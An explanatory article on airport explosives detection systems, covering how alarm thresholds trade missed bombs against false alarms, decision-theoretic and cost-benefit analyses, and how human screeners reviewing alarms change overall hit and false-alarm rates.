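# Human review of automated explosives detection, and the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms

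## How explosives detectors and human reviewers share the work

Automated explosives detection uses scanners and software to find explosive material in baggage, in cargo or underground. In airports, its most familiar setting, a machine scans each bag and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an explosive. A security officer, the screener, looks at the X-ray image and is often allowed to overrule the machine. The machine is called an explosives detection system (EDS). *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*, a paper on harmless test materials for these scanners, uses that term only for X-ray equipment that detects explosives and signals them automatically.

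Both the detector and the human screener can miss a bomb or stop a harmless bag. Setting the detector to alarm more readily reduces missed bombs but increases false alarms. Giving the screener the final decision changes this balance again, because the screener may correct the detector's mistakes or add new ones.

The technology owes much of its spread to the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988, when a bomb in a passenger's bag killed 270 people. In 1994 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified InVision Technologies' CTX-5000 as the first explosives detection system (EDS) to use computed tomography (CT), a medical technique that builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at many angles. For some years only the larger US airports had such machines. According to a study of false alarms by a committee of the National Academies, which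 advise the US government on science, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and ordered that an EDS scan every checked bag on US flights by the end of 2002. Martz and Crawford (2009), in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies*, put the number of systems deployed after the attacks at 1,500, all of them CT machines.

### One bag from scan to decision

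A conveyor carries the bag through a ring on which an X-ray tube and a bank of detectors rotate about twice a second. The detectors measure how much radiation passes through the bag at each angle, and a computer combines these measurements into cross-sectional images. Each point in an image has a number for how strongly the material there absorbs X-rays, which closely tracks the material's density. Some machines measure with two different X-ray spectra, so they can also estimate the material's effective atomic number.

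The detection software divides the CT image into separate objects, estimates the material properties of each, and compares the estimates with criteria that the TSA has set for explosives. CT gives no direct information about chemical composition, as Martz and Crawford point out, so the software cannot distinguish an explosive from a harmless object with matching density and atomic number, and either will set off the alarm. Measurement errors lead to more false alarms because designers have to treat a wider range of values as suspicious.

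One can think of the comparison as producing a score that rises as an object's measured properties more closely resemble those of an explosive. The machine raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Some classifiers compute such a score directly. Others check whether the measurements fall inside a window, and widening the window has the same effect as lowering the threshold. In either case, the machine passes on a yes or no, along with the images and the position of the suspect object.

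In the United States, this scan is Level 1 of the three-level sequence described in TSA's *Checked Baggage Capability Maturation Roadmap* (2023). Bags without an alarm go to the aircraft. If there is an alarm, a Level 2 screener reviews the image and may declare the alarm false and release the bag, a procedure called on-screen alarm resolution. If the screener cannot clear the alarm from the image, the bag goes to Level 3, where officers open it and test it with explosives trace detection, a chemical analysis of tiny residues. Explosives specialists or the local police deal with any bag still unresolved. Other countries follow much the same order of machine, image review and physical search, though the later checks may include dogs or a second type of X-ray.

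Some bags skip the image review and go directly to the inspection room because scanning failed or was incomplete. A bag may be too large for the scanner, the conveyor may lose track of it, or the scanner may fail partway through. Martz and Crawford call these cases "exceptions".

Level 2 exists mainly because Level 3 is slow. A Level 3 hand search requires staff, a controlled room, and a conveyor system that can pull one bag out of the stream and return it to the right flight. The TSA screened about 1.4 million checked bags a day before the COVID-19 pandemic. At that volume, each percentage point of false alarms means somebody has to look again at roughly 14,000 bags a day.

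### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no decision about a bag has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and describe a detector that has scanned 100,000 bags, 100 of which contain a threat.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Bag contains a threat** | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| **Bag is harmless** | 9,990 false alarms | 89,910 correct clearances | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 10,070 | 89,930 | 100,000 |

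The hit rate is the share of real threats that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless bags that the detector flags, here 9,990 of 99,900, or 10%. Engineers often call the hit rate the "probability of detection" and the false-alarm rate the "probability of false alarm."

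Prevalence is the share of all inspected bags that contain a threat, in this case 0.1%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true. Here 80 of 10,070 alarms are true, so the PPV is 0.8%. PPV is easy to confuse with the hit rate, which is the share of threats that trigger an alarm. Unlike the hit rate, PPV depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 4%, PPV would rise to 25% without any improvement in the detector.

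At real checkpoints, bombs are far rarer than in the table. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the actual prevalence of banned articles there as extremely low. Airports raise it artificially to about 2–4% with covert tests and threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored images of threats into the live image stream to test and train screeners.

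Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when threats are rare. The detector in the table classifies 89,990 bags correctly, or 90%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.9% correctly. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) concluded from a study of airport screeners that PPV and sensitivity together describe a detector's reliability better than accuracy alone. They also recommended clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when PPV is below one half.

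An alarm is useful even when the PPV is low. In the table, one in 126 bags with an alarm contains a threat, compared with about one in 4,500 bags without an alarm, so a bag with an alarm is about 36 times as likely to contain a threat. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) states that clearing an alarm is potentially dangerous because explosives are more likely to be in those bags than in others.

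False-alarm figures from airports and laboratories may describe different things. The National Academies committee found that people in the field used "false alarm rate" and "probability of false alarm" interchangeably, and proposed reserving "false alarm rate" for false alarms as a share of all bags scanned. Using all bags as the denominator makes little difference when almost every bag is harmless. The committee also counted exceptions in the overall rate, which matters more because improving the detection algorithm won't eliminate exceptions such as bags the conveyor has lost.

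### What the threshold can and cannot do

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and machines pick out signals from noise, explains why missed threats and false alarms move in opposite directions. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) apply it to baggage screening in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Every bag yields some evidence that a threat is present. Threat bags yield more on average than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap. The threshold, which they call the "criterion", is the level of evidence above which a bag is judged to contain a threat. The hit rate is the share of threat bags above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so fewer threats are missed but more harmless bags are flagged.

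Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the two distributions lie, whatever the position of the line. If both are normal curves of equal width, d' is the distance between their means in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve below which a proportion p of the distribution lies. For the detector in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 2.12.

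If the operator of this detector lowers the threshold until it misses only 10 threats instead of 20, with d' fixed at 2.12, the false-alarm rate doubles from 10% to 20%. This catches 10 more threats but adds 9,990 false alarms. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 1% would leave 999 false alarms but miss 58 of the 100 threats. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs of rates, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve. The best point depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which the curve does not show.

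The detector needs a higher d' to reduce both errors at once. At a d' of 3, the same 100,000 bags could produce 9 misses and 4,995 false alarms, both lower than in the table.

The equal-width assumption is convenient, and for human screeners it seems to be wrong. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional screeners judge simulated bags twice, once as they normally would and once with instructions to reject more readily. If d' were independent of the threshold it should have stayed the same, but it fell under the second instruction. A further experiment, in which 124 security officers rated their confidence in each decision, also pointed to unequal widths. The probable reason is that threats differ in how hard they are to see, which spreads their distribution out. For such cases there is an alternative measure:

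d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

In this formula, s is the width of the harmless distribution divided by the width of the threat distribution. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d<sub>a</sub> with s set at 0.5 alongside d' when the full ROC curve is not available. The correction matters to anyone who hopes to catch more threats by accepting more false alarms. If the detector in the table behaved as those screeners did, doubling its false alarms would cut the misses from 20 to about 14 rather than 10. However, the experiments tested people, and a machine's curve may have a different shape.

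Raising d' usually means measuring the bag better. Adding atomic number to density, for example, can reduce the overlap between explosives and harmless goods. Three-dimensional imaging can also help, at both Level 1 and Level 2. Newer CT machines raise fewer false alarms at Level 1 than older scanners that produce two-dimensional images, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre that also sells screener training. The benefit at Level 2 was less clear for some time. Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, found that screeners detected bombs about equally well with 2D and 3D images, but the 3D images had lower resolution. Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*, held image quality equal and found that screeners detected bombs better with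 3D but took longer over each image. CASRA still considers 3D more efficient overall because fewer false alarms reach the screeners.

Airports do not choose their thresholds freely. According to Martz and Crawford, the US requires a machine to reach a minimum hit rate for every category of explosive and a higher minimum for the average across categories, while keeping its false-alarm rate below a ceiling. The exact figures are secret. The TSA roadmap describes trading the two rates against each other so that new detection abilities do not push false alarms at airports above their existing level. In the National Academies committee's view, the TSA has put detection first and accepts many false alarms as a result.

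### How cabin baggage differs

Screeners of checked bags look only for working bombs, because passengers cannot reach the hold during a flight and a gun or knife there poses no threat to the aircraft. Passengers can reach their cabin bags, so screeners of those bags must also find guns, knives and other banned articles, which explosives detectors do not flag. They therefore traditionally inspect the image of every cabin bag, whether or not the machine has raised an alarm.

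Screening checked bags is therefore a different kind of job from screening cabin bags. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 23* (2020) describes the checked-baggage task as mainly a decision, because the machine has already marked an object and the screener judges whether it is part of a bomb. Cabin screeners have to search the image first. CASRA supports this distinction with a study of which mental abilities go with good detection. The ability to pick a shape out of its background matters for cabin images, but it was unrelated to performance on two-dimensional images of checked bags. Performance on those images was related to perceptual speed and visual memory. This evidence is fairly weak because all the participants had passed a selection test for visual abilities before they were hired, which left less variation to study.

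The National Research Council justified this division of labour in 1999, when US airports were installing their first CT machines. It considered human visual search uniformly unreliable, so it thought it reasonable to have the machine search and the operator resolve alarms. But the machine never took over searching completely. An operator who is confident that an alarm is false still has to search the rest of the image, because there could be a threat elsewhere in the bag.

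Automated explosives detection was used for hold baggage before it reached cabin checkpoints, where it at first assisted screeners who were already inspecting every image. Huegli and colleagues report hit rates of 75–90% and false-alarm rates of 6–20% for the multi-view cabin systems that were state of the art when they wrote. Software for detecting other banned objects, called automated prohibited items detection (APID) software, has followed. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a study of students and professional screeners, reports that airports were testing algorithms for guns and knives.

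### Two choices and four arrangements

For these procedures, an airport or regulator must decide whether a screener may clear the machine's alarm based on the image and, separately, whether anyone views the bags that raised no alarm. These two choices give four possible arrangements.

| | Screener may clear an alarm from the image | Every alarm leads to a second search |
|---|---|---|
| **Screeners view every image** | On-screen alarm resolution with full viewing | Automated decision with full viewing |
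| **No one views images without an alarm** | Alarm-only viewing | Fully automatic screening |

Cabin baggage checkpoints usually use explosives detection with on-screen alarm resolution and full viewing, in which the screener views the image of every bag. The machine's alarms are advisory. The screener can stop a bag that raised no alarm, and so catch a threat the machine missed, but can also dismiss a correct alarm.

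Under an automated decision with full viewing, every bag with an explosives alarm goes to a second search, whatever the image looks like. Screeners still inspect the images for weapons and may stop more bags, which can add to the machine's hits. Because they cannot cancel an alarm, they cannot lose any of those hits, but every false alarm also leads to a second search. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* compares this design with on-screen alarm resolution and recommends that airports consider the automated decision.

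Checked baggage screening usually uses alarm-only viewing, in which screeners see only the images that raise an alarm. This spares them the great majority of images, but image review cannot catch a bomb the machine misses. Screeners can clear false alarms, but they can also mistakenly clear a bag that contains a bomb.

In fully automatic screening, no one reviews the images, and people take part only in the second search. For cabin bags, this would require APID software good enough to take over the search for weapons. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* suggested in 2022 that explosives detection and APID software together might one day make this possible for at least some bags.

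Researchers use the term "compliance" for acting on the machine's alarm and "reliance" for treating a bag as safe because there was no alarm. By rule, an automated decision fixes compliance at 100%, and alarm-only viewing fixes reliance at 100%. Only on-screen alarm resolution with full viewing leaves both to the screener, and the whole system's performance then depends on how well the screener can tell when the machine is wrong.

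Regulators were slow to account for that dependence in official tests. The National Research Council objected in 1999 that the FAA certified the equipment alone, although the equipment and its operator together sometimes performed well below the certified level. It recommended that the two pass a test as one system. Ten years later, Martz and Crawford described US requirements that still covered the machine's hit rate, false-alarm rate and speed but did not include tests of the screeners at Levels 2 and 3.

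## What decision theory says about where to set the alarm

The ROC curve shows which pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate a detector can reach, but not which pair to choose. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to choose given the harm from a missed bomb, the harm from a false alarm and the prevalence of bombs.

### The cost-minimising rule

Suppose that a scanned bag has a probability P of containing a bomb. Letting it through carries an expected loss of P × C<sub>miss</sub>, where C<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm carries an expected loss of (1 − P) × C<sub>FA</sub>, where C<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − P. The alarm is the cheaper choice whenever

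P > C<sub>FA</sub> / (C<sub>FA</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

The same arithmetic applies in medicine. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of a radiologist who takes further action when the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. By the formula, that threshold is right if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 2% implies a ratio of 49. In the paper's illustration, the lower threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 30 more of every 100 women without cancer.

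A scanner cannot supply P on its own, because P depends on how common bombs are as well as on what the scanner measures. The likelihood ratio (LR) captures the scanner's part. It is the probability of getting a given measurement from a threat bag, divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless bag. A ratio of 1 means that the measurement fits both kinds of bag equally well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of a bomb before the scan by this ratio to give the odds afterwards. If p is the prevalence, the odds before the scan are p / (1 − p), and the rule for raising an alarm becomes

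LR > ((1 − p) / p) × (C<sub>FA</sub> / C<sub>miss</sub>)

The first factor grows as bombs become rarer, and the second shrinks as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm. The best operating point on the ROC curve is where the slope equals this cutoff. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile up to that point, after which the extra false alarms do more harm than the extra hits prevent.

Swets and his co-authors credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 as part of signal detection theory, then a theory of electronic signals. David Green and John Swets explained the theory to psychologists in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. The original formula also includes the benefits of correct decisions. It reduces to the version above if each cost is the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one.

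Practice has lagged behind the theory. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) complained that many fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His examples were HIV tests and inspections for dangerous flaws in aircraft structures. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns later applied the formula to choosing which US air passengers get quicker screening.

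### A worked example

If a miss costs $3 billion and a false alarm costs $5, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of a bomb is above one in 600 million. The table gives the likelihood-ratio cutoff for three levels of prevalence. It also shows what each cutoff would mean for the previous section's hypothetical detector, which has a d' of 2.12, if both distributions are normal with equal variance.

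| Prevalence | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true (PPV) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.17 | 97% | 41% | 1 in 43 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.7 | 79% | 10% | 1 in 120 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 17 | 40% | 0.9% | 1 in 215 million |

At the TSA's pre-pandemic volume of 1.4 million checked bags a day, these prevalences correspond to about five bombs a year, one every two years, and one every twenty years, respectively.

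A miss costs 600 million times as much as a false alarm in every row, yet the best setting ranges from flagging two bags in five to flagging fewer than one in a hundred. The setting varies because the expected loss from an unexamined bag depends on prevalence. That loss is $30 at a prevalence of one in 100 million, $3 at one in a billion and 30 cents at one in 10 billion. If a search costs $5 and always finds the bomb, then at the highest of these prevalences it would pay to open every bag even without a scanner, and the scanner is useful for identifying bags that are safe enough to skip. At the lowest, a search is worth the money only if the scan has raised the odds of a bomb at least 17-fold.

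Justifying a low threshold therefore requires a claim about how common bombs are, as well as the claim that a miss is far worse than a false alarm. With these costs, when a bag's measurements are equally likely with or without a bomb, the rule favours flagging it only if more than one bag in 600 million contains a bomb.

The PPV is tiny in all three rows. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2015) considers an easier case, an imaginary cargo scanner with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. When about 1% of items contain a threat, 15% of its alarms are true. At one bomb in a billion bags, the same scanner would give one true alarm in about 56 million. For half of its alarms to be true at that prevalence, it could give at most about one false alarm per billion harmless bags. Cazares concludes that, in general, a high PPV is impossible for very rare threats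 unless the false-alarm rate is practically zero.

The PPV can be tiny even when the threshold is set correctly. In the first row of the table, the threshold with the lowest expected cost produces one true alarm in 43 million. A PPV below the break-even probability of one in 600 million, however, is a warning that the threshold is too low. If the detector keeps its original setting, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and prevalence is one in 10 billion, only one alarm in 1.25 billion is true. Each alarm then costs about $5 but prevents an expected loss of only $2.40.

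### What a missed bomb costs

The $3 billion in the example is close to the direct cost of losing one full airliner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) value 300 deaths at about $2 billion, using $6.5 million per life from a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. The aircraft adds $200–250 million, and the crash investigation brings the total to about $2.5 billion. For a plane carrying 150 passengers, they estimate $1.5 billion.

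The wider economic damage is probably larger, and estimates differ enormously. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that put the loss above $15 billion if a missile brought down an airliner, US airspace closed for a week and air travel fell by 15% for six months. Another study assumed a two-year recovery and estimated $214–420 billion. Stewart and Mueller consider that range too high because adding up losses sector by sector can count the same loss twice. They also expect the public to react less strongly to a bomb than to a missile, because authorities can tighten screening quickly after a bombing. They use a mean of $25 billion and an upper limit of $50 billion, the latter based on an estimate of what the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the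 US economy.

Using $25 billion instead of $3 billion lowers the three cutoffs to 0.02, 0.2 and 2. This makes the case for a sensitive detector much stronger, although at one bomb in 10 billion bags the rule still requires evidence that points towards a bomb.

However, a missed bomb does not always destroy an aircraft. Stewart and Mueller estimate that a bomb in the cabin has a 35% chance of failing, and that the aircraft has a 50% chance of surviving an explosion. On those figures, the expected cost of a miss is about $8 billion. They argue that governments should in principle count a catastrophe at its expected cost, even though people fear it more than the same losses spread over many accidents, because governments can absorb losses that would ruin an individual. In practice, they allow some extra weight and accept a security measure that costs up to three times its expected benefit, a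 margin that British safety regulators commonly use for workplaces. Tripling $8 billion gives $24 billion, slightly below the original mean.

### What a false alarm costs

The $5 figure is harder to check against published work. Stewart and Mueller report a TSA budget request of $218.9 million for 5,355 officers and managers to run body scanners, or about $41,000 per position. For a 2,000-hour working year, that is roughly $20 an hour, so $5 would have bought about 15 minutes of an officer's time at 2011 prices. An image review that takes seconds costs much less, but a hand search by two officers may cost more, even without counting the room, the equipment and any delay to the flight.

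How much trouble one more false alarm causes also depends on how busy the airport is. In *Explosives Detection Keeps Pace With Modern Technology*, which describes a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, McGuire (1992) notes that hand searches are most burdensome when bad weather coincides with peak travel. Airports, airlines and security officials each gave more weight to the error they would have to answer for. In McGuire's account, airports and airlines wanted a high threshold because they had to pay for staff, while security officials wanted a low one so that small bombs would not get through.

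False alarms may themselves lead to missed bombs. Cazares warns that operators who see too many false alarms may respond late, ignore them or switch the system off. If so, a lower threshold catches fewer bombs than the ROC curve predicts. Researchers have tested this effect in experiments with screeners.

False alarms may lead to deaths outside the airport as well as lost time. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that existing aviation security leads to at least 500 extra road deaths a year in the United States, because some people drive to avoid it and driving is much more dangerous than flying. At $6.5 million per life, those deaths amount to $3.25 billion a year, more than the direct cost of losing an airliner. The estimate covers all the inconvenience of airport security, so it can't be used to calculate the harm from a single false alarm.

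For the detector in the example, raising the hit rate from 80% to 90% would add 51 million false alarms a year at the TSA's pre-pandemic volume. At $5 each, they would cost $255 million. If a miss costs $3 billion, the extra hits are worth about $1.5 billion a year when one bag in 100 million contains a bomb, $150 million at one in a billion, and $15 million at one in 10 billion. The benefit exceeds the cost only at the highest of these three prevalences.

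### Cost-benefit studies of aviation security

The most detailed published estimates address whether security measures are worth buying. Where to set an alarm threshold is a different question, but answering it requires the same inputs. In their 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller calculate the benefit of a measure by multiplying the yearly probability of an attack, the loss from a successful attack, and the reduction in risk that the measure provides. They set the probability at 15% a year, rounding up from two attacks in 16 years. They counted those two to allow for plots that began abroad, although no one had tried to bomb an airliner in the United States for decades.

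Their model has 18 layers, from intelligence work to the chance that the aircraft survives, and each stops some share of attackers. Together the layers defeat 93% of attempts by a terrorist organisation determined to go ahead. Removing the checkpoint and its document checks would lower this by 3.5 percentage points. If a successful attack causes a loss of $25 billion, the checkpoint's contribution is worth about $130 million a year, compared with the $900 million of checkpoint spending that they attribute to stopping bombs. The ratio of benefit to cost is 0.15, well below the minimum of one-third that they accept. Dog teams exceed that minimum, at 0.44, and air marshals have the lowest ratio, at 0.02.

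These results rest heavily on judgement. There is little data on how often each layer stops an attack, so the authors translated phrases such as "probably not" into percentages. They assume the layers work independently and that checkpoint screening stops 30% of attackers. They acknowledge much higher estimates, including 75–85% from a former chief risk officer of the TSA, as well as covert tests in which checkpoints often failed. Using 80% in their model raises the checkpoint's ratio to about one-third, right at the threshold for passing. The model also leaves out checked baggage, so it cannot show whether an EDS in the baggage hall is worth its cost.

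The 2011 paper estimated how often attacks would have to occur for body scanners to justify their cost of $1.2 billion a year. With average values for losses and risk reduction, there would have to be more than one attack originating from US airports every two years. To be 90% sure that the scanners were cost-effective, one would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year.

Stewart and Mueller wrote at the time that the TSA had not done a cost-benefit analysis before deciding to install the scanners. However, the TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), declassified in 2024, had a first version dated 30 June 2010, so the agency had at least a secret analysis before their article appeared. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013)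 objected that the TSA had no good reason to classify its risk estimates. The Mercatus Center, another think tank, argued in a comment with the same title that the agency's published analysis tried to justify a choice it had already made. Without the agency's figures, outsiders can challenge Stewart and Mueller's assumptions but cannot replace them with better ones.

### Unknown prevalence and attackers who respond

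The rule depends on the prevalence of bombing attempts, which nobody knows. McGuire considered ten attempts a year among 40 million international passenger boardings, or one in 4 million. With the costs in the example, that would put the cutoff below 0.01 and justify an extremely sensitive detector. Stewart and Mueller's probability of 15% a year, spread over roughly 600 million passengers, is one in 4 billion. The cutoff is then 6.7 if a miss costs $3 billion and 0.8 if it costs $25 billion, so a bag with neutral evidence should set off the alarm only at the higher cost.

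The historical record is of limited help in estimating the probability of an attack. Stewart and Mueller note that US carriers have transported tens of billions of checked bags since Lockerbie without losing an aircraft to a bomb in one of them. If the number is 20 billion, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such losses is about one in 7 billion bags. But this rate covers only bombs that got past screening and destroyed an aircraft. It excludes devices that officers found, devices that failed to explode, and attempts that people abandoned because of the screening.

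Prevalence also differs between groups of passengers. If one group is ten times as likely to carry a bomb, its cutoff should be a tenth as high. INFORMS (2008), the US society for operations research, describes an economic analysis by Virta and colleagues that supports concentrating effort in this way. They compared scanning every passenger's bags with scanning only the bags of passengers selected by a prescreening system, and found that extending the scans to everyone bought much less security per dollar. The result assumes that the prescreening selects the right people.

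A more fundamental objection is that deterrence makes prevalence depend on the threshold. If good detection keeps attackers away, bombs become rare, and an official who puts the lower prevalence into the formula will raise the threshold and weaken the deterrent. The proper comparison is of how many bombs would get through at each threshold, including any change in the number of attempts.

In the example with one bomb in a billion bags, raising the hit rate from 80% to 90% cost $255 million a year and saved $150 million. The change would break even if it also deterred two-thirds of the remaining attempts. It is doubtful that ten extra points would deter that many, because the true hit rate is secret and attackers can respond only to what they believe it is. Seeing a scanner may deter them equally well at either setting. Attackers may also choose another target, and Stewart and Mueller consider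 the supply of alternatives almost unlimited. If attackers switch targets, deterrence protects aircraft but saves society less than calculated.

Attackers can also adapt to the detector. The likelihood ratio compares harmless bags with threat bags of the kinds engineers have tested. An attacker who learns what sets off the alarm will try to stay below the threshold, which shifts the threat distribution towards the harmless one and reduces d'. The threshold that was optimal in tests then misses a larger share of bombs than it did before.

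One defence is to make the decision less predictable. Scurich and colleagues report that the TSA chooses passengers for quicker screening partly at random, with better odds for those who appear lower-risk, so that no attacker can count on being chosen. They calculated how this affects the error rate, assuming that half the passengers are low-risk and both types of error are equally serious. With a d' of 2, a moderate amount of randomness raises the average error rate from 16% to 30%. With a d' of 1, the rate starts at 31% and rises by only about a tenth to a third. Randomness therefore increases errors most when detection is most accurate. For baggage, an operator could add randomness without missing more threats by searching some bags at random in addition to those that raise an alarm, and the only drawback would be the extra searches.

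### Fixing the hit rate instead

Regulators can avoid deciding how bad each error is by fixing the rate of one and minimising the other. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that a likelihood-ratio cutoff gives the lowest rate of one error when the rate of the other is fixed. A regulator who requires a hit rate of 90% would have the manufacturer lower this cutoff until the machine detects 90% of test threats, and no other way of using the same measurements would produce fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe the reverse, which fixes the false-alarm rate at a tolerable level, such as 10%, and maximises the hit rate.

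Setting a minimum hit rate is practical because a laboratory can measure hit rates by scanning bags of known content, but it cannot measure the prevalence of bombs at airports. The US certification rules follow this approach. They set a separate minimum for each category of explosive, which also gives some protection against adaptive attackers, because a machine cannot pass by doing well on average while missing most of one category.

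A regulator who sets a required hit rate still implicitly assumes some combination of error costs and bomb frequency. For the detector in the example, a required hit rate of 95% brings a false-alarm rate of 32%. If a false alarm costs $5 and one bag in a billion contains a bomb, required hit rates of 80%, 90% and 95% are optimal only if a miss costs about $3 billion, $8 billion and $17 billion respectively. If only one bag in 10 billion contains a bomb, each of those miss costs is ten times as high.

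A strict limit on missed threats causes more false alarms when the evidence is weaker. In Scurich and colleagues' model of passenger screening, allowing no more than 1% of riskier passengers into the quicker lane would keep about 90% of low-risk passengers out of it if d' (how well the evidence separates the two groups) is 1, and 62% if d' is 2.

When false alarms are limited, moving the threshold may not be enough to reach the required hit rate. McGuire reports that the FAA's standard at the time limited the false-alarm rate to 5%. At that rate, the detector in the example would catch only 68% of threats. To catch 90% within that limit, a detector would need a d' of at least 2.93.

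## What probability models say about adding a human reviewer

Certification tests measure the machine's hit rate, but at most airports a person also helps decide which bags are stopped. A reviewer who can cancel alarms lowers the system's hit rate below the machine's, and one who can add alarms raises it. Basic probability gives the size of each effect if we know how the reviewer treats bags with and without alarms.

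### Clearing alarms and adding alarms

In alarm-only viewing, the system stops a threat only if the machine raises an alarm and the reviewer upholds it. The same is true of a harmless bag, so

combined hit rate = machine hit rate × share of true alarms upheld

combined false-alarm rate = machine false-alarm rate × share of false alarms upheld

Neither share can be more than 1, so however skilled the reviewers are, they can only lower the two rates or leave them unchanged.

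The opposite rule lets either party stop the bag. A threat then gets through only if the machine misses it and the reviewer misses it too:

combined hit rate = machine hit rate + (1 − machine hit rate) × share of the machine's misses that the reviewer finds

The false-alarm rate follows the same pattern, so this rule raises both rates. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) applies the rule to a simulated computer network with several detectors. One detector caught 62% of attacks, and three together caught 95%. The false-alarm rate was 5% for each detector alone and 14% for the three together.

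On-screen alarm resolution with full viewing combines the two rules. Its hit rate is the machine's hit rate times the share of true alarms the reviewer upholds, plus the machine's miss rate times the share of missed threats the reviewer finds.

### One machine and one reviewer in four arrangements

In a hypothetical example, a machine has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. The reviewer upholds 90% of the machine's true alarms and 20% of its false ones. Among bags without an alarm, the reviewer finds 50% of the threats and flags 3% of the harmless bags.

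| Arrangement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| On-screen alarm resolution with full viewing | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88 | 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.056 |
| Alarm-only viewing | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 |
| Automated decision with full viewing | 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.975 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.176 |
| Fully automatic screening | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Out of 1,000 threats, alarm-only viewing misses 145 and the automated decision with full viewing misses 25. But the automated decision with full viewing sends almost six times as many harmless bags to a second search as alarm-only viewing.

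With on-screen alarm resolution and full viewing, the reviewer makes the final decision on every bag, so the rates of 0.88 and 0.056 are the reviewer's own rates when the alarm is visible. The machine affects the results only by changing the reviewer's decisions, and in this example the final hit rate is lower than the machine's would have been alone.

The results depend heavily on the share of true alarms that the reviewer upholds, which researchers have measured in experiments with screeners. If the reviewer upholds only half of them, the hit rate in alarm-only viewing falls to 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, so the system misses more than half of threats even though the machine detects 95% of them. Having the reviewer look at the remaining bags as well raises the hit rate only to 0.50. Under an automated decision it stays at 0.975, because no one can clear an alarm.

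Whether a reviewer is worth having also depends on how they compare with raising the machine's threshold, which would also reduce false alarms. If the machine's two distributions are normal with equal variance, its d' is 2.68, and raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 3% would leave a hit rate of 0.79. Alarm-only viewing reaches 0.855 at the same false-alarm rate, so this reviewer does better than a higher threshold. The advantage disappears if the reviewer upholds fewer than 83% of true alarms. A reviewer who upholds half of them does far worse than a higher threshold, despite being better than chance at telling true alarms from false ones.

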